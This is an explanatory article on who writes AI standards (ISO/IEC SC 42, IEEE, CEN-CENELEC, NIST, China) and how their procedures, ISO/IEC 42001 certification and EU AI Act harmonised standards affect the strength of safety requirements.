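# Competing AI standards: who writes them, and whether they strengthen or weaken safety requirements

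## What standards are and how they are made

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Engineers have long used standards to specify how much pressure a water pipe must withstand or what shape a plug must have. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) specify, for example, what the term "AI system" covers, how to measure a model's errors and what processes its developer should have in place. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Many bodies write AI standards at the same time. These include the international organisations ISO and IEC, through a joint committee called SC 42; the European organisations CEN and CENELEC, through a committee called JTC 21; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the engineers' association IEEE; and industry groups, certification firms and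 AI companies. A developer may therefore find several standards on the same matter, some stricter than others, and it is an open question whether this protects the public better or worse.

The standards profession uses a narrower definition, in which a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for NIST, quotes this definition from Guide 2, the general vocabulary of ISO and IEC. People often call a company's or an agency's own rules "standards" too, though no consensus process produced them. A note to the definition adds that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, which is a demanding condition for AI. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a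 set of NIST slides from March 2026, lists terminology and testing methods as ready for standardisation, datasets for testing as needing more scientific work, and interpretability (understanding why a model produces the outputs it does) as still needing significant foundational work.

A requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, would have different force in different kinds of document. A law would bind every developer within its scope, and the state could punish those who ignored it. Guidance is a regulator's own advice, which the regulator can rewrite without an outside vote. (NIST distinguishes the voluntary guidelines it issues from standards in the ISO sense.) A benchmark supplies test questions and a scoring rule but obliges nobody to run the test or reach a particular score. A company can pledge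 in its own words to test its models, and can usually withdraw the pledge. A standard would state the requirement as a numbered clause with defined terms, which any developer could adopt and an outsider could check. These categories mix in practice, since a law can refer to a standard and a standard can name a benchmark.

### Four kinds of content

Two documents can both be AI standards and have almost nothing in common. Most of what they contain is of four kinds:

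- Terminology. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives that people set.
- Test method. ISO/IEC 4213 describes how to measure the performance of a model that sorts items into classes.
- Management system. ISO/IEC 42001 tells an organisation how to run its processes for developing or using AI.
- Product requirement with a pass mark. China's GB/T 45654-2025 sets the share of harmful questions that a text or image generator must refuse.

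The Chinese standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets numerical pass marks. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, at least 90% of a service's answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable, and the service must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions drawn from a bank of at least 500 that it should refuse. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish performance standards, which state what a product must do (a pipe must hold a given pressure), from design standards, which state how to build it (a pipe must be copper of a given gauge). The Chinese standard has elements of both, since it sets requirements for a service's answers and also requires more than 98% of a sample of the training data to pass an automated check. The letters "GB/T" mark it as recommended rather than mandatory, but it becomes an obligation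 in practice when the regulator cites it. An editor's note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, the English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

A certificate for one kind of content is little evidence about the others. A developer with a management-system certificate has shown an auditor that it has a process for handling risk and follows it. The audit need not involve testing the model, which might still fail a refusal test. A model can also pass a refusal test although its developer has no process for catching faults in the next version. Conformity with a test method shows only that someone measured properly, whatever the result. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the same mistake with a coffee pot, where an electrical safety standard that covers the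 cord but leaves out the heating element gives no confidence in the pot.

Even certificates of the same kind are not always interchangeable. The European Commission has asked for a new quality-management standard for the EU's AI Act because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match what the Act requires. Some standards contain nothing to certify. *It's Crystal Clear* (2010), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, warned that any certificate for ISO's guidance on social responsibility would be a misuse of that guidance.

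### From proposal to published text

AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds broadly the same stages at all standards bodies: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication and review. Different people can change the text at each stage, which matters for safety requirements. ISO and IEC publish their procedures in a rulebook called the Directives, and ISO/IEC (2026) is the first edition to apply one set of procedures to both organisations. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN for Germany or ANSI for the United States. A national body can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote, or as an observer. *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach* (Diab, 2024), a presentation by the chair of the AI committee, SC 42, listed 39 participating members and 25 observers on the committee, with one vote per country.

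A company that wants the dangerous-capabilities clause to become an international standard cannot file the proposal itself. It must first persuade a national body, a committee, the management of ISO or IEC, or one of certain partner organisations to do so. The proposer supplies an outline or, preferably, a first draft, nominates a project leader, and controls the wording at this stage. The participating members then vote, normally over 12 weeks. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and if, in a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of the approving countries nominate experts. The scope is hard to widen afterwards. If the proposal covers only biological and cyber risks, adding a third danger takes another two-thirds vote.

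A working group then writes the working draft. National bodies and partner organisations appoint its experts, most of whom act in a personal capacity, not as delegates. The experts decide whether the clause reads "shall test", which is a requirement, or "should test", which is a recommendation; whether "release" includes use inside the company; and who may do the testing. Only registered experts take part, apart from guests, whom the group's convenor can invite to at most two meetings.

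Once the working group agrees on a text, it goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, for eight to 16 weeks of comment. National bodies can now propose changes to the wording, and the committee must respond to every comment but need not accept it. For example, if the German body asked for testers independent of the developer, the working group could accept the change, soften it or reject it. Drafts circulate until the chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus. The chair may skip this stage if the experts already agree and skipping it would not compromise consensus or quality.

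At the enquiry stage, the public can comment on a draft through national bodies. All national bodies receive the draft for a 12-week vote. According to ISO, they show it to as many people in their countries as possible and base their votes on the comments. (Some other standards bodies show drafts only to members or selected groups.) A university laboratory or a consumer group can suggest a stricter clause, but its national body decides whether to pass the suggestion on. A national body that votes no must give technical reasons, and it may not make a yes vote conditional on changes to the text.

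The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions are not counted. The quarter rule lets countries that took no part in the drafting influence the result. If only SC 42's 39 participating members voted, and all of them did, ten votes against would block the draft. If the 25 observers also voted, all in favour, blocking it would take 14.

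After the enquiry vote, the working group reviews the comments and can still change the substance. If it makes no technical changes, the approved text goes straight to publication. Otherwise, a final draft usually goes to a six-week vote under the same thresholds. At that stage the technical content is fixed, so comments are held for the next revision and staff correct only errors before publishing.

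The time limits for writing and reviewing standards are long for a field that changes as fast as AI. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, but they can grant one extension of up to 12 months. The committee may start a revision at any time and must review a first edition within five years. If it confirms the text unchanged, the next review can be up to 12 years later. A revision goes through the drafting and voting stages again, and the same people control the wording at each stage.

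Committees can also use quicker routes with lighter checks. A committee needs only one eight-week ballot to publish a Technical Specification on a subject still under development. For an urgent market need, it can issue a Publicly Available Specification by simple majority, which an outside organisation may already have written. An industry group's testing protocol could therefore become an ISO/IEC publication even though no ISO/IEC working group drafted it. The Directives also permit competing specifications of this type on the same subject.

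### Consensus

Standards bodies say their legitimacy comes from consensus. The Directives use Guide 2's definition of consensus, which does not require unanimity but does require general agreement, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take all views into account.

The committee's leadership decides case by case who counts as an important part of the interests concerned. If one expert from a safety organisation repeatedly insists on independent testers, the leadership may find that the expert does not speak for an important part of those interests, record the objection and carry on. If it does find the opposition sustained, it must try in good faith to resolve the matter, but sustained opposition is not a veto. The objector can appeal. In the enquiry and final votes, sustained opposition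 is no longer considered, and the result depends on the voting thresholds.

So consensus means either that no group the leadership considered important kept opposing the text, or that the leadership tried to satisfy such a group and failed. It is not evidence that the text is strict. A demanding clause is more likely than a vague one to provoke lasting opposition from those who must comply with it, although participants who want stricter requirements can also oppose a clause because it is too weak.

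### Conformity assessment, certification and accreditation

A published clause protects people only if someone checks whether developers meet it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets the vocabulary for such checks, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that an object, such as a product, process, person or organisation, fulfils specified requirements. A developer that attests that its own model meets the clause is making a declaration. Certification is attestation by a body that is independent of the developer and has no interest as a user of the model. A check by a consultant acting on the developer's behalf and under its control still counts as the developer's own.

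For the imagined clause, a laboratory would put the test questions to the model and report the results, but this alone would not certify that the model meets the clause. A certification body would review the evidence, decide whether the model meets the clause and issue a certificate. It might repeat the checks later to keep the certificate valid. An accreditation body would then examine the certifier. Accreditation, like certification, is a formal statement by a third party, in this case that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. The BIPM's page *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes the international association above the accreditation bodies, a single organisation that took over the roles of two older ones on 1 January 2026.

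Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies, at the top of this chain, declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them and also assess one another. Standards bodies do not check how their standards are used. ISO, for example, issues no certificates, and it points out that accreditation is not compulsory, so a certifier can work without it. A certificate gives assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. How much assurance it gives depends on the certifier's competence and impartiality, and on the wording of the clause being audited. Even a flawless audit against a clause that says "should consider testing" establishes very little about the model.

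### The bodies and how they pay their way

The main bodies differ in who decides on the text and in what makes anyone follow it. ANSI is a special case because it accredits other organisations to develop American National Standards rather than writing them itself, according to the *Glossary* of the US Standards Portal.

| Body | Public or private | Who votes | What gives the text force |
|---|---|---|---|
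| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Private | National standards bodies, one vote each | Voluntary use, contracts, reference in law |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Private | European national standards bodies | The same, plus a presumption of conformity with EU law for harmonised standards that the EU cites |
| IEEE | Private | Groups of individual or corporate members | Voluntary use, contracts, reference in law |
| ANSI | Private | The developers it accredits, under its rules | Voluntary use, contracts, reference in law |
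| NIST | Public | Nobody; the agency decides after taking comments | Voluntary use, contracts, reference in law |
| Standardization Administration of China | Public | State bodies issue the text | Law for GB standards; citation by regulators for GB/T standards |
| Certification firms and industry groups | Private | The owner of the scheme, or its members | Contracts and customers' demands |
| AI companies | Private | The company alone | The company's own promise, contracts |

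Most of these bodies are private because standards grew out of agreements among engineers and manufacturers, who needed parts from different factories to fit together. Many governments left the work to them and relied on the results. This is still declared policy in the United States, where NIST promotes an industry-led, market-driven and voluntary approach in which government agencies are one set of stakeholders among many.

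A private association has to pay its staff without tax revenue. Much of the money comes from members' dues and from selling the texts, since the Directives forbid the hosts of meetings to charge participants a fee. Copyright protects the sales. ISO and IEC own the rights in all their drafts and standards, though their national members may republish the texts as national standards. Guide 2, ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), which contains the definition of "standard", costs €234.74 from a reseller. Some standards are free to download, including the AI terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989. The price matters most where a law relies on a standard, because people must then pay to read rules that affect them.

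## Consensus standards from ISO/IEC and IEEE

The ISO/IEC committee SC 42 and the engineers' association IEEE both publish AI standards for worldwide use and decide on them by consensus and ballot. The main difference is that countries vote in SC 42, while individual engineers or companies vote in IEEE.

### How SC 42 works

JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, created SC 42 in 2017. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, where it agreed to cover societal as well as technical concerns. ANSI, the US national body, runs its secretariat. Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired it from the start and, according to ISO, will do so until the end of 2027.

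The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed six published standards, 22 in development and 31 participating countries. By September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025), it had 40 published documents, 61 active projects, 49 participating countries and 26 observers. The reseller iTeh's catalogue, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists 45 published documents, and the committee's page at ISO links 59 standards to the UN's development goals. As membership grows, blocking a draft takes more votes. If all 49 participating members voted and no observers did, it would take 13 votes against, up from ten when there were 39 members.

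Five working groups do most of the drafting. They cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational approaches, and their convenors come from Ireland (two), the United States, Japan and China. Six more groups work jointly with other committees on testing, health, functional safety, language processing, conformity assessment and finance. More than 800 experts take part, most of them sent by their employers. Over 85 other committees and outside organisations have liaison status, which gives them access to drafts but no vote. These include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the benchmark consortium MLCommons and IEEE itself.

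Open conflict is rare at the plenary level. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records decisions as unanimous unless it notes otherwise. Disputes over wording probably end earlier, in the working groups and comment rounds, where outsiders cannot see them.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management-system standard for AI. The project was approved in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The final vote closed on 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), and the standard was published the same month. India has adopted it word for word as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024).

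The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. It has the same clause structure as ISO's standards for quality management and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its system. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its top management then issues an AI policy, which must commit to meeting applicable requirements and to improving the system continually.

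For the risk assessment, which comes next, the organisation must set criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. It identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and their consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, and compares the results with its criteria. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A separate impact assessment covers how deploying the system, its intended use and its foreseeable misuse would affect people and societies. The organisation must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but need not publish it.

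The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk. An annex lists 38 of them, including a process for staff to report concerns and a requirement to define tests for an AI system and the criteria for using them. None is compulsory in itself, but the organisation must compare its chosen controls with the list and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies what it included and what it left out. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept whatever risk remains.

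Finally, the organisation repeats the assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are due, and it monitors whether the controls work. It also runs internal audits with impartial auditors, reports the results to top management and corrects any failure to follow the standard or its own rules.

The standard therefore requires an organisation to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) likewise concludes that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law.

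### A certified company and a risky model

A hypothetical certified developer is about to release a model that can answer questions about biology. In its impact assessment, the company lists as a foreseeable misuse that a novice might seek help making a biological weapon. In its risk assessment, it rates the consequences as catastrophic and the likelihood as low. Its criterion for acceptable risk is that its safeguards block at least 80% of dangerous requests in its own test, and they block 83%. The designated manager accepts the remaining risk, the internal auditor finds every record in order, and the company releases the model.

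The company has not breached the text, even though about one dangerous request in six gets through. It would have if it had skipped the assessment, kept no records or released the model without the manager's approval. A score of 74% would not have settled the matter either, because the annex's guidance says the company should then "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", for example in the system's intended use or its performance requirements. The company could restrict who may use the model, or make a planned and documented change to the criterion.

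This freedom has limits. If a law prohibited the release, going ahead would break the commitment in the company's own policy. An auditor could object that the test was too poor to give valid results, or that the 80% criterion contradicted the company's stated policy. But the auditor could not replace 80% with 99%, because the standard sets no figure.

The process still has some value, because the company has had to write down the danger and a named manager has had to accept it. If someone later misused the model, a court or regulator that obtained the records could see who knew what before the release. If the company had adopted the control for reporting concerns, an employee who thought 80% too low could have raised the issue that way. The guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals for people who do so.

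### What a certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's process, not its models, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, and it does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that the standard also lacks a classification of the ways AI fails and a measure for scoring a system's risk. A buyer therefore cannot use the certificates to compare two certified developers' models.

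The organisation also sets the boundaries of its management system, so it could obtain a certificate that covers its customer-service products but not the team that trains its largest models. Readers of a certificate need to check which activities it covers.

A certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A developer may release several models in that time, and the certifier need not approve any of them. In July 2025, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out the competence that auditors of AI management systems need. This was 19 months after the standard they audit against, and until then certifiers had only the general rules for auditing management systems.

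### How far SC 42 has gone on frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Three kinds of document would most directly affect their safety: a method for testing them, a method for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave) and a threshold beyond which a developer must not release them. As of late 2026, SC 42 has published a general document on testing and begun work on red teaming, but has not set a release threshold.

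*ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025), as listed by the Estonian standards body EVS, explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards, which ISO, IEC and IEEE publish jointly, to AI systems. Testers choose techniques based on a system's risks. A developer that had identified biological misuse as a risk would therefore have a reason to test for it, but the text's stated scope includes no list of dangerous capabilities to guide a developer that had not. A companion text on verification and validation is still a draft, according to the AI Standards Hub.

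The red-teaming project dates from April 2025. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* gives its scope as technology-agnostic guidance on planning attacks, carrying them out and reporting the findings, for all types of AI systems. The project is still at an early stage, as is another on assessing systems that produce text from prompts, the only one in the testing series aimed specifically at chatbots. ISO says the second document will contain requirements as well as guidance and will treat safety as a part of quality. It is also due to build on the red-teaming text, so a delay to that text could hold it up.

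Some finished documents deal with related problems. One sets out a framework for keeping automated systems controllable, including how control passes between a machine and a person. Another describes mathematical methods for proving that a neural network is robust. SC 42 has also started projects on reporting AI incidents and on the risks of generative AI. However, the scopes in iTeh's catalogue mostly describe terms, guidance and processes, and an early overview of trustworthiness expressly excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness.

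The plans for later years are cautious. In the 2025 business plan, the group on computational approaches puts a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) five or more years away. The joint group on testing gives the same timeline for a document on systems that keep learning after release. Even small changes take time. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed 36 months for an amendment to its terminology standard, with publication due in October 2026.

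### How IEEE writes standards

IEEE's standards arm has no national delegations. A committee of one of IEEE's technical societies sponsors a project, and the IEEE Standards Board authorises it. Anyone interested in the subject can then join the working group, but voting in the final ballot requires membership of the standards arm or payment of a fee.

IEEE standards projects follow one of two models. In an individual project, participants represent themselves rather than their employers, and each has one vote. In an entity project, the members are organisations such as companies, universities and public agencies, each with one vote. Under both models, the draft goes to a balloting group. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. IEEE's balance rules are meant to stop any one interest, such as producers, from dominating the group.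 The drafters must respond to comments, and unresolved objections go back to the voters in another round.

Under IEEE's rules, a university researcher could help draft the dangerous-capabilities clause from the previous section and vote for it without first persuading a national body. In an entity project, a developer could vote against the clause in its own name, and in an individual project, each of its engineers could vote against it. In SC 42, national bodies cast the votes, and they can filter out a company's narrow commercial interest or a safety researcher's demand. IEEE has no such filter and relies on balance within the group that happens to sign up.

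IEEE is not obviously faster than ISO/IEC. It began its 7000 series on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in 2016 and published IEEE 7000 in 2021. That standard describes a process in which a project team identifies the people a system will affect, determines which of their values are at stake, and turns those values into design requirements that it can trace through to the finished system. Other standards in the series cover privacy, bias, fail-safe design and well-being.

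IEEE 7001, on transparency, comes closer to measuring a product. It names five groups who need to understand an autonomous system: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group it defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. For example, if a care robot brings an elderly person their medicine, level 1 for users means they have accessible information about how the robot works, with example scenarios. Level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask the robot why it has just done something and get an immediate answer, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5 the robot explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to what the user needs.

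An assessor can use the scale to score an existing robot, and a buyer can use it to specify a new one. A hospital could write "level 3 for users" into a contract and check on delivery whether the robot answers the question. The standard leaves the choice of level to the designer or buyer, who should base it on the system's ethical risks. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it supplies a graded scale, but neither standard sets a pass mark. The scale measures a system's ability to explain itself rather than the safety of its behaviour.

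IEEE also runs a certification scheme, CertifAIEd, with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor first profiles the system and its risks to determine which criteria apply. The assessor then examines the evidence, and a separate certifier decides whether to award the mark. Unlike a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the mark can apply to a particular AI product or service. None of the four subjects covers dangerous capabilities, so the mark does not certify that a model is free of them. An IEEE programme wrote the criteria without the formal ballot used for the 7000 series, so they lack the consensus behind those standards.

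### Who uses these standards

National bodies have taken up ISO/IEC 42001 readily. Standards Australia adopted the text unchanged in February 2024, two months after it first appeared, as *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). iTeh's *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists Slovenia's 2026 edition, which carries the EN prefix of a European standard. In the United States, NIST mapped its own risk framework onto the standard's final draft, clause by clause, so that users of one can navigate the other. The *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) of the parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, describes widespread attention from industry and governments.

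It is easier to show that these standards attract attention than that organizations use them. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin because certification by accredited bodies began only in 2024–2025. Certification firms also have an interest in making demand look strong. BSI, the UK's member of SC 42, offers the standard, training and certification together on its sales page, *ISO/IEC 42001*.

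Early adopters told the AI Standards Hub that the standard gave them a formal structure for managing risk, but that it was hard to identify risks when AI systems were changing so fast. *CORTEX* cites several studies that associate the standard with better organisational practice. Neither source shows that certified companies release safer models. Showing that would require comparing them with similar companies that had no certificate.

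The clearest sign of acceptance for IEEE's standards is that ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as a joint standard in 2022. IEEE also offers standards from the 7000 series for free, which removes one obstacle to using them. The City of Vienna was among the first to earn IEEE's CertifAIEd mark. These examples show goodwill from other standards bodies and a few early users, but they are little evidence of how many developers follow the 7000 series or whether any leading AI company does.

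### Why consensus, and at what price

Supporters of consensus standards cite expertise and trade. Few regulators could assemble 800 specialists in data, testing and medical software, and none could do so across 75 countries. World Trade Organization rules direct governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a developer that follows a common text is less likely to face different demands in every market. On the cover of the final draft of 42001, ISO/IEC asks voters to bear in mind that national regulations may one day refer to it. Wide agreement also makes a text harder to dismiss as one country's industrial policy.

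The same breadth pushes these standards towards setting requirements for processes rather than results. ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool, a shop with a chatbot and a company that trains frontier models, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. Countries with different laws and politics also find it easier to agree that an organisation should assess its risks than to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

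Kavanagh (2026), writing for AI governance practitioners in *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line*, objects that real safety work concentrates on outcomes, while standards such as ISO 42001 are only inputs. Kavanagh cites the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London to argue that compliance documents can exist without real assurance about the system they describe. On this view, the work begins with certification. The hypothetical biology model illustrates the problem, because dangerous answers got through even though every document was in order.

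Defenders of process standards can reply that setting a pass mark too early might be worse. If the test is poor, developers will train their models to pass it and the public will trust the result. A process standard at least requires a company to look for risks that no test yet covers. This is a good argument for delaying pass marks where the science of measurement is weak, but a less persuasive one for letting each developer decide alone how much risk the public should bear.

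Standards bodies that work by consensus can set pass marks. IEC's committees have long agreed on numerical limits for electrical appliances, such as how hot a surface may become, and engineers agreed on a graded scale for AI in IEEE 7001. The appliance limits rest on established tests and long experience of accidents. A pass mark for frontier models would require agreement on both a test and a tolerable level of risk. SC 42 has so far begun work only on the test.

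## European standards with legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has accepted the text, authorities presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Following an ISO/IEC or IEEE standard does not in itself give a company any special legal status.

Since 1985, EU legislators have put broad "essential requirements" into law and left the technical detail to standards bodies. Early laws of this kind covered products such as toys and pressure vessels. The AI Act of 2024 applies the same method to software and to fundamental rights, which engineers have much less experience measuring.

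### From the AI Act to the Commission's request

The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Articles 9 to 15 set the essential requirements for the system itself, and Article 17 requires its provider (roughly, the company that puts it on the market under its own name) to run a quality management system. The wording is broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify a level or a way to measure it.

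In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the missing detail. It replaced this request in June 2025 with one that refers to the Act's final text. The European Commission lists ten subjects:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
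- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a system is on the market
- conformity assessment

The request tells the drafters which legal requirements to cover and leaves the technical answers to them. It does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had issued no request for such models by the time of the update. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity. A requirement to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities therefore cannot currently gain legal effect through European standards.

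### Drafting, public enquiry and assessment

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, the committee adopts international standards from bodies such as SC 42 where possible and writes its own where European law or needs differ. Experts join through their national standards bodies, as they do in ISO.

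The participating bodies do not share working documents with outsiders. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. In its reply to the Ombudsman's questions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises how the Act takes effect. They explain the law, comment on drafts and warn of problems, but they do not write the standards or vote on them.

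A finished draft goes to a public enquiry and a vote of the national bodies, much as in ISO. Normally the drafters then revise the text and the national bodies approve it in a second ballot, the Formal Vote. Once approved, the draft becomes a European standard, which the members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt unaltered as a national standard. The members come from 34 countries, including the UK, Switzerland and Türkiye, so a standard written to support an EU law also becomes a national standard in countries outside the EU. At this stage the standard has no special legal effect in any country.

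The Commission then assesses whether the standard does what the request and the Act require. For the AI standards it has chosen to rely on its own staff instead of the outside consultants it can use for such work. They apply a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which includes these criteria:

- The requirements are coherent with EU legislation and do not reinterpret it.
- The wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices.
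- Tests are reproducible, so that compliance is objectively verifiable.
- The requirements concern the product's design and properties, and not the company's competence or resources.

A clause requiring the maker of the applicant-ranking software to test it on "enough" applications would probably fail the assessment, because two auditors could disagree about how many are enough. If a standard fails, the Commission can withhold legal effect from it and consider writing its own rules, known as common specifications.

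### Citation and the presumption of conformity

If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. This step, called citation, gives the standard its legal effect. Annex ZA of each standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements, and the presumption of conformity applies only where the two correspond.

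If an authority suspects that the applicant-ranking software keeps inadequate logs, but the provider has followed a cited standard on logging, the authority must show that the software breaks the Act anyway. Without such a standard, the provider would have to explain why its own way of keeping logs satisfies the law, and would bear the risk that the authority disagreed. The provider must still comply with the Act, and an authority with good evidence can rebut the presumption. But the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which matters a great deal when a small national office is dealing with a large developer.

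Standards can also determine whether an outsider checks a product. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. For products that contain high-risk AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, covering all the Act's essential requirements for the AI system. A weak standard could therefore set low requirements for a product and also remove the third-party check that might have caught the resulting problems.

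Providers may still meet the Act's requirements without using harmonised standards, but the presumption of conformity is a strong incentive to use them, particularly for companies that cannot afford a legal dispute about what "appropriate" means.

### What the *James Elliott* judgment held

The EU's Court of Justice considered the status of these standards in *James Elliott Construction* on 27 October 2016. An Irish builder had sued a supplier of crushed stone after cracks appeared in a building's floors and ceilings. The contract required stone that met a standard based on a European one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard.

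The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. Although a private body had written the standard and nobody was obliged to follow it, the standard implemented an EU law, the Commission had requested and supervised the work, and publishing its reference gave it legal effects. But the Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract, and that the presumption that went with it did not settle whether the stone was of good enough quality under Irish sales law. By the same reasoning, a presumption under the AI Act should not protect the provider of the applicant-ranking software from a claim under employment discrimination law.

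The judgment described the European Commission's supervision as "detailed monitoring", but how detailed it must be is still disputed. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepts that it must monitor the drafting and verify the final text. It also maintains that it has no power to interfere with technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law. On this view, it can reject a test that allows too many errors to satisfy the Act, but it cannot write a stricter limit into the text. Rejection causes delay, so the later a standard arrives, the harder it is for the Commission to reject it.

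The Commission has since moved its citations of harmonised standards from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section. It regards a draft standard as outside EU law until it is cited. This status also affects public access, because the Court ruled in 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions.

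### How a legal duty becomes a checkable clause

EN 18286, on quality management, is the standard furthest along this route. It supports Article 17, which lists what a provider's quality management system must include, from a strategy for complying with the law to a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The draft that went to public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines quality as compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers. Customer satisfaction, the usual concern of quality management, plays little part in the draft.

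Many of the draft's clauses address items listed in Article 17. The last column of the table below gives examples of evidence an auditor might request from the maker of the applicant-ranking software.

| Duty in Article 17 | Clause in the draft | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 | A list of the legal duties that apply, with the way the company meets each one |
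| An accountability framework | 5.3, on roles and authorities | A document naming who can stop a release |
| Testing and validation | 8.4 | Test plans and dated results for each version |
| Data management | 8.5 | Records of where the training applications came from |
| Monitoring after release | 9.4 | Figures on whom the software has shortlisted since it went on sale |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 | A written procedure and a log of past reports |

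Article 17 requires the provider to set up, implement and maintain a system for monitoring its software after release. An auditor could not judge whether a provider had complied without first deciding what such a system has to do. A standard might translate the requirement into a checkable clause, under which the provider must compare the software's results with its pre-release tests every three months, record any difference and have a named manager sign the record. The auditor could then ask for last year's four records, and the provider would have failed to meet the clause if any were missing.

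The draft is still vague in places. It allows providers to take their size into account as long as they keep the rigour the law requires, so an auditor has to decide whether a five-person company needs everything that a large one does. The draft also has clauses on staff competence and resources, although the checklist gives priority to requirements on the product. This mismatch comes from the Act, because Article 17 imposes a duty about how the provider is organised.

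The result is still a management-system standard, so following it does not show that the software treats women fairly. The standards for Articles 9 to 15 are supposed to cover the software itself, and they contain the harder choices.

### Value judgements in the drafting

Article 9 requires a provider to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". It sets neither an acceptable level of risk nor a method for determining one. The drafters have no long record of accidents to consult, unlike the engineers who set limits for electrical appliances.

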